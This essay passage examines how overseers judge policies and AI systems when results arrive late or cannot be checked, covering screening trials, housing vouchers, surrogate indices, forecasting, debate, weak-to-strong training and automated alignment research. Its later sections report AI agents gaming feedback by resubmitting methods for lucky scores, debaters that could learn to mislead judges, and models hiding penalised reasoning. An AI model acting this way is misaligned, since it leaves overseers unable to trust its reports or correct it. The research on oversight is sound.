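A Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening avoided both problems by randomising real patients and following them up (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). The trial's 105,934 women had their mammograms read either by two radiologists or with the help of AI. In the AI group, the software determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and helped them spot cancers.

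Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, a statistically significant difference. The false alarm rate was the same in both groups. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, were 12% less common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76), but this difference was not significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial met its main goal of ruling out a 20% increase.

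The two results are less independent than they look, because the detection rate depends partly on interval cancers:

$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{\text{cancers found at screening}}{\text{cancers found at screening} + \text{interval cancers}}$$

The percentages imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, given the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Screening must then have found roughly 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the other. So screening found about 80 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Even if the number of interval cancers had not fallen, the detection rate would have risen to about 78%.

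Some of the extra cancers might have caused trouble only after the two-year follow-up, and others might never have caused any. A higher detection rate alone does not distinguish between these possibilities. The rate improved for invasive cancers but not for cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, which is somewhat reassuring because the latter are more likely to be harmless.

| Measure | When it is available | What it can show |
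|---|---|---|
| Physicians' rubric scores | Within minutes | Whether an AI's advice matches expert opinion |
| Death rates estimated from old records | As soon as the policy is trained | Whether a policy looks promising enough to test |
| Cancers found at screening | After follow-up tests | Whether AI finds more cancers |
| Detection rate and interval cancers | After about two years | What share of cancers screening misses, and how many appear later |
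| Deaths in a randomised trial | Often after many years | Whether patients live longer |

A trial would need about 590,000 women in each group, 11 times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of confirming a 12% drop in interval cancers. These cancers are a proxy for deaths from breast cancer, which are even rarer over the same period. Interval cancers are probably a safer proxy than suppressed irregular heartbeats, because software that reads images has no toxic effects on the patient, though it can still lead to treatment for a cancer that would never have harmed her.

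## What do public policy and forecasting show?

In public policy, researchers who measure results too early can draw the wrong conclusion even when the measurements are accurate. Combining several early measures can reduce how long researchers must wait, but only for effects that those measures pick up. Experts who predict a policy's results tend to be too optimistic unless they have seen how similar policies turned out. Feedback on results has improved both people's and language models' forecasts of events a few months away, but this feedback is unavailable for questions that take decades to resolve.

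### A housing experiment that seemed to fail

Between 1994 and 1998, an experiment called Moving to Opportunity enrolled 4,604 low-income families who lived in public or subsidised housing in very poor parts of five US cities. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) randomly assigned them to three groups. One group received a rent voucher and help finding a home, but for the first year they could use the voucher only in areas with a poverty rate below 10%. Another group received an ordinary voucher, and a control group received neither. About half of the families offered the restricted voucher used it to move.

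HUD's *The Moving to Opportunity for Fair Housing Demonstration Program Final Impacts Evaluation* reports that earlier research had led many people to expect large benefits. After four to seven years, adults in the restricted-voucher group felt safer and had better mental health than the control group, but they did not earn more, and their children's test scores were no higher. After 10 to 15 years, the adults also had lower rates of diabetes and extreme obesity, but the evaluation still detected no effect on their earnings and found no economic gains for their children.

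Chetty, Hendren and Katz (2016), in *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children*, then linked the families to tax records up to 2012. Children who were under 13 when their families enrolled earned $1,624 a year more in their mid-twenties if their family had been offered the restricted voucher. For those whose families used it, the gain was $3,477, or 31% of the control group's average. Children who were 13 to 18 at enrolment earned $967 a year less, though this could be due to chance. The pattern fits the explanation that each year in a better neighbourhood helps a child, but moving is disruptive and teenagers have too few years left to make up for the disruption.

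The same tax data show why the earlier evaluation missed the gains:

| Children included | When researchers measure earnings | Effect of the voucher offer on yearly earnings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 13 at enrolment | Age 24 or over, 2008–2012 | +$1,624 | $662 |
| All ages | Age 24 or over, 2008–2012 | +$303 | $578 |
| Under 13 at enrolment | Age 24 or over, 2008 only | +$1,841 | $1,340 |
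| Under 13 at enrolment | Age 16–21 | −$31 | $230 |

Analyzing all the children together hid the benefit to the younger ones. In 2008, only 552 of the younger children were old enough to include, so the data were consistent with anything from a loss of about $800 to a gain of about $4,500. Measuring earnings at ages 16 to 21 provided more data but showed no effect, because the gains appeared only after the children had finished their education.

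Suppose an AI adviser had been learning which families to offer vouchers. In the mid-1990s, experts giving feedback on its actions would have favoured offering vouchers widely, and there was no feedback on outcomes yet. Four to seven years later, the adviser would have concluded from feedback on earnings that the vouchers were a waste of money, and the 2008 data would have supported that conclusion. Feedback on health and safety would have favoured the vouchers at both dates. The adviser would not have learned to give priority to families with young children until the data up to 2012 were available. Those data showed that the experts had been right to be optimistic about the young children's earnings, but not about their parents'.

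Stopping early would have missed a large benefit. Chetty and colleagues estimate that the 31% gain, if it lasts throughout a child's career, is worth about $302,000 in lifetime earnings. The counselling cost $3,783 per family that moved. The researchers had predicted this pattern from a separate study of five million families, which makes it less likely to be a false discovery from looking at subgroups after the fact. When they reassigned the vouchers at random in 5,000 simulations, fewer than 1% produced results as strong in any of 12 subgroups.

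Moving millions of families is impractical, as the Harvard Gazette (2026) notes, so some of the same researchers studied HOPE VI, a federal programme that rebuilt run-down public housing. In *Creating High-Opportunity Neighborhoods*, Chetty, Diamond and colleagues (2026) found that average incomes in the rebuilt neighbourhoods rose, but adults living in the public housing saw no gains. The average probably rose because better-off people moved in, so an overseer who scored the programme on neighbourhood income would have wrongly credited it with making those adults richer.

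### Predicting late results from several early ones

The surrogate index is a way to estimate a policy's long-term effect without waiting for it. Medical researchers often rely on a single proxy outcome, such as suppressed heartbeats. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measures instead, and let data decide how much each one counts. The method needs two sets of records. An experiment shows how the policy changes the early measures, and separate records of other people show how those measures predict the late outcome. In the simplest version,

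$$\text{estimated long-term effect} = \sum_k \gamma_k \big(\bar S_k^{\text{treated}} - \bar S_k^{\text{control}}\big)$$

where $\bar S_k$ is a group's average on early measure $k$, and $\gamma_k$ is how much one extra point on that measure raises the predicted outcome. Suppose smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 5. If older records show that each point in mathematics goes with a 0.5-point higher graduation rate, and each point in reading with a 0.3-point higher one, smaller classes should raise graduation by $4 \times 0.5 + 5 \times 0.3 = 3.5$ percentage points.

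The estimate is correct under three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness.** The people who received the policy were comparable to those who did not, which random assignment ensures.
- **Surrogacy.** The early measures together meet Prentice's criterion, so the policy affects the late outcome only through them.
- **Comparability.** The early measures predict the late outcome in the same way in both sets of records.

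Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a programme from the 1980s that helped Californian welfare recipients find work. In a randomised trial in Riverside, it raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. The researchers pretended not to know this. They built an index from the employment, earnings and welfare records of 13,725 people in three other places, then used only the first few quarters of data from Riverside:

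| Quarters of Riverside data used | Estimate from the surrogate index | Average effect so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 points | 4.9 points |
| 3 | 4.2 points | 10.4 points |
| 6 | 6.1 points | 11.7 points |
| 12 | 6.5 points | 10.8 points |

After a year and a half, the index was close to the nine-year result. Projecting the early effect forward unchanged would have overestimated that result by more than 80%, because the programme's effect faded. The test worked even though Riverside pushed people to take any job quickly, while the other sites put more emphasis on training.

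The test was fairly easy, though, because the first six quarters make up a sixth of the nine-year average that the index had to predict. The researchers could also tell that six quarters were enough only because they had the nine-year results. An evaluator who stopped after one quarter would have concluded that the programme did very little. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a library of indices that have matched long-term results in past trials, so that evaluators of a new job-training scheme could look up how long to wait.

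An index fails when a policy affects the late outcome by a route that the early measures miss. Smaller classes might raise earnings by improving social skills that tests don't capture, in which case an index of test scores would underestimate the benefit. An index can also overestimate a benefit. Informative advertisements that get more clicks probably lead to more purchases, so an index based on clicks would overrate a clickbait advertisement that attracts people with no interest in the product. Adding the time spent on the seller's website would reduce this error. But researchers can't tell from the two sets of records whether the index misses a route, because neither set contains both the policy and the late outcome.

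An index built from test scores and teenage earnings would probably have missed the effect of the Moving to Opportunity vouchers on younger children's later earnings, since the vouchers improved neither measure. College attendance was a better early sign. Among the younger children, the restricted voucher raised it by 2.5 percentage points from a base of 16.5%, several years before the difference in earnings became clear.

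In *Estimating long term treatment effects without long term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang tested the method on nine long-running trials in development economics and found that it tended to underestimate long-term effects. A learner trained on such estimates would be too quick to abandon policies whose benefits come late.

### How well do experts foresee results?

If experts could predict a policy's effects accurately, overseers could approve or reject it without any early measures. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, compared experts' predictions with the results of 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people. The trials tested nudges, which are small changes in how an organisation presents a choice, such as a reworded letter. Two of the largest US "nudge units", which design and test nudges for governments, ran the trials, and the paper included every trial, whether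 or not the nudge had worked.

On average, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the letter or message encouraged by 1.4 percentage points. The average was 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. The forecasters included academics and practitioners, and most of them overestimated the nudge units' results. People who worked on nudges professionally, however, were almost perfectly calibrated.

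DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap between the two sets of trials to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Suppose a nudge raises a response rate from 17.5% to 18.9%. A trial would need about 12,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect. With 430 per group, the result would be statistically significant only if the measured effect exceeded about 5 percentage points. If journals publish mainly significant results, the published effects will be several times too large.

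Forecasters who learned from journals therefore shared an error, much like overseers trained on the same outdated textbook, and surveying more of them would not have removed it. The practitioners probably did better because they had seen ordinary results, including disappointing ones. Their good forecasts relied on outcome feedback from very similar policies, so they offer little reassurance that practitioners could forecast the results of untried policies as well.

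Overestimating the effect of every nudge by the same amount would do no harm if the overseer only had to choose between nudges, because their ranking would stay the same. It would matter if the overseer were choosing between a nudge and another use of the money, such as hiring more staff.

### Blaming decisions for bad luck

Overseers who wait for the result before judging a decision can let the result bias their judgment. In five experiments reported in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), students read descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, along with how each had turned out. The students knew everything relevant that the decision-maker had known, but they still rated the thinking as better, or the decision-maker as more competent, when the result was good. Students who were asked agreed that the outcome should not affect their ratings, but it did anyway.

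*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer and colleagues, 2023) repeated the first of the original experiments with 692 participants instead of 20 and again found outcome bias.

One of the main advantages of action feedback is that a knowledgeable overseer needs few cases, and outcome bias removes this advantage. Suppose that 90% of patients with some condition survive after surgery and 80% survive on drugs. A surgeon who knows these figures can approve the decision to operate after reading a single case. A reviewer who judges the decision by whether the patient lives is in effect counting deaths, and would need about 200 patients per treatment to have an 80% chance of showing that surgery is better.

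Judging decisions by their results is more misleading when disasters are rare. If skipping a safety check causes an accident 1% of the time, there is a 60% chance that 50 skipped checks in a row will do no harm. A reviewer influenced by results would have approved of all 50. Overseers can avoid this bias by recording their judgement before they learn the result, but they also lose any useful information the result contains.

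### Accountability for process or for outcomes

Psychologists have also studied how feedback changes the people who receive it. Under process accountability, people expect to justify how they reached a judgement, while under outcome accountability, they expect to be judged on whether they were right. Early experiments mostly favoured process accountability. In a 1996 study by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, people who had to justify their procedure gave better-calibrated probabilities, while accountability for outcomes alone made judgements noisier. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) cites the study as evidence that accountability helps under some conditions.

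A much longer experiment produced the opposite ranking. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand participants in a ten-month forecasting tournament to process accountability, outcome accountability, both or neither. The process standard was a set of recommended methods, such as comparing an event with similar past events. Forecasters accountable for outcomes were more accurate than those accountable for process, and the gap grew over time. By the end, it was about as large as the advantage of working in a team instead of alone. Forecasters accountable for both were almost as accurate as those accountable only for outcomes.

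Forecasters who used more of the recommended methods tended to be more accurate, so the methods were not at fault. A more likely explanation is that people judged by their accuracy could drop a method that didn't suit a question and find something better, while people judged by their methods had less reason to. The length of the tournament probably mattered too. Many questions resolved over the ten months, so forecasters could learn from their results and adjust. In a single laboratory session, accountability for outcomes adds pressure but gives people little chance to learn.

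Forecasters under process accountability were better at passing on what they knew. Other people became more accurate after reading their explanations. An organisation that wants to teach its methods to newcomers might therefore choose process accountability and accept slightly worse forecasts.

Outcome accountability also has limits. In the experiments reported in *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), accountability generally did not improve judgements on politically charged tasks or tasks where chance played a large part, and it sometimes made them worse. People can learn little from results when luck largely determines who was right.

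Managers may choose between process and outcome accountability for reasons unrelated to accuracy. According to the review *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, people in political debates tend to want outcome accountability for those they distrust and process accountability for those they trust. The review also criticises earlier experiments for overlooking what people infer from each kind of accountability about how their evaluators see them. Such inferences have no obvious counterpart in AI training, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about machine learning.

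### Language models trained on resolved questions

Forecasting gives developers outcome labels that no overseer has to judge. Nobody needs to know in March whether a bill will pass by June, because in July anyone can look it up. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter language model read a question, gave a probability $p$ and received the reward

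$$R = -(p - y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The squared error, averaged over many questions, is the Brier score, and lower is better. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) points out.

This reward encourages honest probabilities. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, answering 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.21. Answering 100% gives an expected penalty of 0.30, because the penalty is 1 in the 30% of cases where the event does not happen.

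Training on outcomes in this way improved Brier scores by 5–10%, according to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025). A 10% improvement would lower a score of 0.20 to 0.18. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, report that one 14-billion-parameter model was as accurate as larger frontier models and better calibrated. They also describe a model trained on tens of thousands of questions generated from news articles, though nobody had yet tested it in expert tournaments or with real money.

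After enough training, forecasting models can drift towards answers near 0% or 100%, which suggests that they have stopped weighing the evidence. Xu et al. warn that rewarding a model for a single outcome can teach it to rationalise whatever happened. Faulty reasoning can earn a reward in forecasting, as it can in mathematics, but each forecasting label is less informative because even a perfect forecaster is often on the wrong side of 50%.

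Scoring forecasters on many questions reduces the effect of luck. Suppose that each event in a set has a 70% chance of happening, and that one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 80%. The first forecaster's expected advantage in Brier score is only 0.01 per question, much less than the variation due to luck on any one question. Detecting that advantage with 80% probability takes about 660 resolved questions, which news and prediction markets can supply quickly.

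Developers can also let AI agents practise on events that have already resolved, which avoids waiting for outcomes. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) replays such events, keeps 230 for testing, and withholds both the outcomes and the market's probabilities from the agents. But as Xu et al. note, resolved questions can appear in a model's pretraining text, so the model may already have been trained on the answers. Using events that are still open avoids this problem but requires waiting for the answers.

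None of this produces labels for questions that take decades to resolve. A forecast of a policy's effects in 2056 can't be labeled until then. Training a model to make thirty-year forecasts about the past would require one that had read nothing written in the past thirty years, and a century contains only three separate thirty-year periods to learn from. Stuhlmüller and Byun expected AI to improve fastest where results are plentiful, and forecasting seems to fit that pattern.

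Practice on short-range questions could still improve long-range forecasts if the same habits work for both, such as checking how often similar events have happened before. This assumption resembles the comparability assumption behind the surrogate index. It is plausible for slow, regular processes such as population ageing, but much less so for the effects of a new technology, where the causes that matter in thirty years may not affect any outcome that forecasters can check this year.

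## What can be done when neither steps nor results can be judged?

Overseers who can judge neither an AI system's steps nor its results can break the task into smaller questions, use AI critics to point out mistakes, or train a strong model on imperfect labels and hope it learns more than the labels contain. All three methods have worked in experiments, but on tasks where researchers could check the answers. Overseers can also abstain, run small trials or wait, but these help only if they would eventually recognise a good result.

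### Breaking a task into questions people can judge

Stuhlmüller and Byun's proposal to split long tasks into short ones led to experiments at Ought on questions about scientific papers. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, started with a two-step program that picked the most relevant paragraph of a paper and then answered from it. They ran it on papers for which they had correct answers, traced each mistake to the step that caused it, split or rewrote that step, and tried again. These are their results on papers they had set aside for testing:

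| Question about a medical trial | Answers tested | Two-step program | Final program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| How well did participants keep to the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |

Splitting the task made mistakes easy to locate. On the third question, the two-step program often answered that the paper didn't mention the matter when it did. In all 51 such cases, the first step had picked a paragraph that didn't contain the answer, an error that someone with no medical training could have noticed.

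But the researchers always had the correct answers, and their own sense of a good process was unreliable. To find out whether a trial used a placebo, they first copied their own reasoning by listing the groups of patients and asking whether one of them received a placebo. They also tried the cruder method of checking every paragraph for evidence, which produced almost all of the improvement. For the third question, they added a step that reread the selected paragraphs together and kept only the necessary ones. This lowered accuracy from 61% to 54%, but an overseer without the answers would probably have approved the step because it sounds sensible.

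Models can also make errors when combining correct sub-answers, and checking each sub-answer would miss these errors. For example, a model might know the year a composer was born and the year a bridge opened, yet get the composer's age at the opening wrong. Press and colleagues, whose work Reppert and colleagues cite, found that when models answered every sub-question correctly, they still got the full question wrong about 40% of the time.

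*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar danger in AI safety research, where developers would combine many findings into one judgement of whether a system is safe. Suppose five tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If they fail independently, all five will miss it once in 100,000 cases. If there is a 2% chance that a shared assumption makes them all miss it, the risk is about 2,000 times higher. Bowkis and colleagues point out that the overall judgement can then be wrong even if no single piece of evidence is wrong.

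### Debate and critiques

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, AI systems argue in front of a judge who knows less than they do. A judge who could not have found a flaw in a long program may be able to confirm it once a critic supplies an input that makes the program fail.

In early experiments, debate helped when the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't, but it helped less when the judge could read it too. This suggests that part of the benefit came from debaters quoting evidence, rather than from the judge checking arguments better.

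Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate with judges who could see everything. A strong model answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its answer. A second copy of that model, the critic, could agree or disagree, and a weaker model, the judge, then decided whether the answer was right. For comparison, the judge also decided after hearing only from the model that gave the answer, a set-up called consultancy. They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles, and scored the judge with a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers.

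| Debaters and judge | Task | Problems solved alone (debater, judge) | Change in judge's score with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
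| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |

Where debate helped, the judges accepted fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. Accepting fewer wrong answers is more useful than rejecting fewer right ones, because a learner produces more of whatever its overseer wrongly accepts.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge treated the criticism as a claim to check. A large gap in ability between debater and judge was not enough, since the last pair in the table had a wider gap than the larger Qwen pair but did not benefit from debate. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked the answer much less often after seeing the criticism. Elasky and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only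 five pairs. Developers could test a critic and judge for both conditions before relying on them, but finding out whether the critic is better requires problems with known answers.

Most of the benefit came from a single critique. Removing the later rounds, in which the models replied to each other, made no measurable difference. Critiques are therefore a less demanding alternative to full debate, though earlier work found that AI critics sometimes report problems that don't exist.

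The later rounds may matter more during training, especially if the judge is weak. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested a judge weakened by turning off its written reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. This judge remained most reliable when the first model answered, a second model responded and the first replied. It was less reliable without the reply, and least reliable with only the first model's turn. The reply gave no advantage with the normal judge. Even with a second model responding, the weakened judge was much less reliable than the normal one, so debate did not make up for its lack of ability.

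An overseer may also start with a mistaken belief. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes experiments on ten scientific and technological discoveries, in which about half of the judges began with the wrong general belief. People corrected their judgements through debate, but weaker AI models didn't. Less confident judges benefited more, so debate may help least when an overseer is wrong and confident.

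All of these experiments used questions with known answers. On harder questions, a debater might make a persuasive argument with a flaw that neither the critic nor the judge can find. Researchers have designed forms of debate to reduce this risk in theory, but debaters trained to win could learn to mislead judges, as models trained with RLHF misled evaluators. A 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, which Elasky and colleagues discuss, compared oversight in four games. Debate did best for a given gap in ability, but its success rate still fell as the overseen system became stronger.

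### Learning more than the overseer knows

Weak-to-strong training uses the overseer's flawed labels and relies on the learner to improve on them. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe the problem as training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Researchers hope that the strong model already has the relevant knowledge, so the labels only need to show it which question to answer.

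The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model trained on weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model trained on true labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with true labels, a PGR of 0.97 means the strong model reaches 79.4% with the weak model's labels. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that nine AI agents found methods that achieved a PGR of 0.97 on a set of chat data after 800 combined hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000. But calculating a PGR requires the true labels, which overseers don't have in the hardest cases.

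Whether a strong model can correct its overseer depends on the kind of mistakes the overseer makes. Suppose a junior reviewer labels research claims as sound or flawed and gets 20% of them wrong. If the mistakes are random, no rule can predict them, so the best the model can do is learn to tell sound claims from flawed ones. It then matches 80% of the labels and is more accurate than the reviewer.

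Now suppose that the reviewer's only mistake is to accept flawed claims that come with an impressive graph, and that the reviewer always makes it. A model that learns this habit can match every label, while one that judges the claims correctly still matches only 80%. Training to match the labels therefore favours the habit. The model might learn to recognise sound claims first, and stopping early might preserve that ability, but developers can't tell from the reviewer's labels when to stop.

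### Safety research as a test

AI safety research is a useful test of these methods because it includes some problems that a program can score and others that nobody can score reliably. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and hiding uncertainty. For each failure, five AI agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received scores on three to five tests.

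The best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. They also outperformed the original model on a separate test that the agents never saw. When the agents optimised only one test, the improvement did not generalise, so using several different tests seems to have been important.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy scores. The result still shows how much agents can achieve with quick and fairly reliable feedback on outcomes.

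Even here, the agents sometimes gamed the feedback. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those an agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating, but they warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

Overseers cannot easily substitute reading the agents' work for measuring its results. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes research runs that each produced a couple of hundred code submissions full of jargon. Researchers who looked through them often formed a biased or incorrect impression. Penalising what a model writes in its visible reasoning can make that reasoning less informative, because the model may learn to leave out what is penalised.

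Choosing what to research is harder to score. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked ten safety researchers to rate 135 research proposals written by a model. Four researchers rated each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The table gives the share of comparisons in which a researcher's preference matched that of someone in the other pair:

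| Researcher's stated confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Two people choosing at random would agree 50% of the time, so the researchers as a whole did no better than chance, even after discussion. Only the confident judgements made after discussion clearly beat chance. Baig and colleagues kept those judgements if they also showed a difference of at least two points on a five-point scale, which left 92 pairs of proposals. They estimate that other experts would agree with 77% of the labels on these pairs.

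Fable 5, the best of the AI models tested, agreed with the experts on 60% of the 92 pairs. Guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 did barely better than chance, and the other models did no better. At a low reasoning setting, Fable 5 agreed on 48%. The comparison somewhat favours the experts, who could discuss the proposals while the models could not. Still, models that can find a good method when a test scores it don't seem to predict which projects experts will prefer.

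### Does agreement show that experts are right?

*TASTE* uses human judgement as the ground truth because nothing better is available for such tasks, but agreement is not the same as correctness. Suppose that two experts each pick the better proposal with probability $q$, independently of each other. They then agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

Experts who agree 77% of the time could equally well be right 87% of the time or 13% of the time. The formula also doesn't apply if the experts share a mistaken belief, as many cardiologists did about suppressing extra heartbeats.

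The researchers' reasons for disagreeing show what kind of knowledge was missing. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about earlier work. Discussion can correct those mistakes. In 23% of cases they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, which an experiment could settle. In another 21% they weighted or combined importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. No experiment would fully settle that, because they partly disagreed about what makes research good.

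The experts also spent only about ten minutes reading and discussing each proposal, so their labels may not reflect what they would conclude after a day's work. A model that matched the labels perfectly would be a good substitute for a quick expert opinion, but developers would not know whether it could choose research that succeeds.

### Abstaining, small trials and waiting

An overseer who can't judge a case can decline to label it. This avoids rewarding bad work, but it leaves the hardest cases without supervision. In *TASTE*, keeping only confident judgements after discussion raised agreement from 49% to 68%, but just 65 of 353 comparisons (18%) remained.

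Developers can also train a model to abstain when it is unsure. For example, a right answer could earn 1 point, a wrong one lose 3 and "I don't know" earn 0. A model that is right with probability $p$ would average $p - 3(1-p)$ points by answering, so it should answer only if $p$ is above 75%. Developers can award these points only if they know which answers are right, so they would have to train on questions they can check and hope that the model also abstains when it is unsure about questions they can't. This may not be easy to teach. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the agents closed only 39% of the gap for models that hide their uncertainty.

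A small, reversible trial can show whether an action works when nobody yet knows. Suppose the diabetes adviser proposes an unfamiliar dosing rule, and specialists think it equally likely to bring 10 units of benefit or 12 units of harm if every patient follows it. Refusing the rule yields 0 units, and adopting it for everyone yields −1 on average. Trying it first on 5% of patients yields an average of −0.05 units during the trial. If the trial always reveals whether the rule works, and the clinic then adopts the rule only if it works, the plan yields an average of $0.5 \times 10 - 0.05 = 4.95$ units.

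This depends on measuring the right thing. If the clinic relies on a proxy that gets the direction of the rule's effect wrong, it will adopt the rule only when the rule is harmful. The plan will then be worth −6.05 units, which is worse than adopting the rule without a trial. Small trials also miss rare harms. If 300 patients follow the rule without a serious problem, the true rate of such problems could still be as high as about 1%. A trial is reversible only if stopping it undoes the damage, which it could not do for the heart patients who died.

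If the effects take years to appear, the overseer has to wait for them or use an earlier sign. *TastyBench*, another test of research judgement, ranks papers by how quickly they gain citations. This requires no expert, but citations measure attention, so a mistaken paper can still rank highly.

Carrying out both proposals in some of the pairs would test the experts in *TASTE* more directly. If experts really pick the better proposal 77% of the time, about 25 pairs would give an 80% chance of showing that they do better than chance. The proposals were modeled on human-written ones for four-month projects, so the test would require about 50 projects of that length. Someone would then have to judge which project in each pair had produced the more valuable result.
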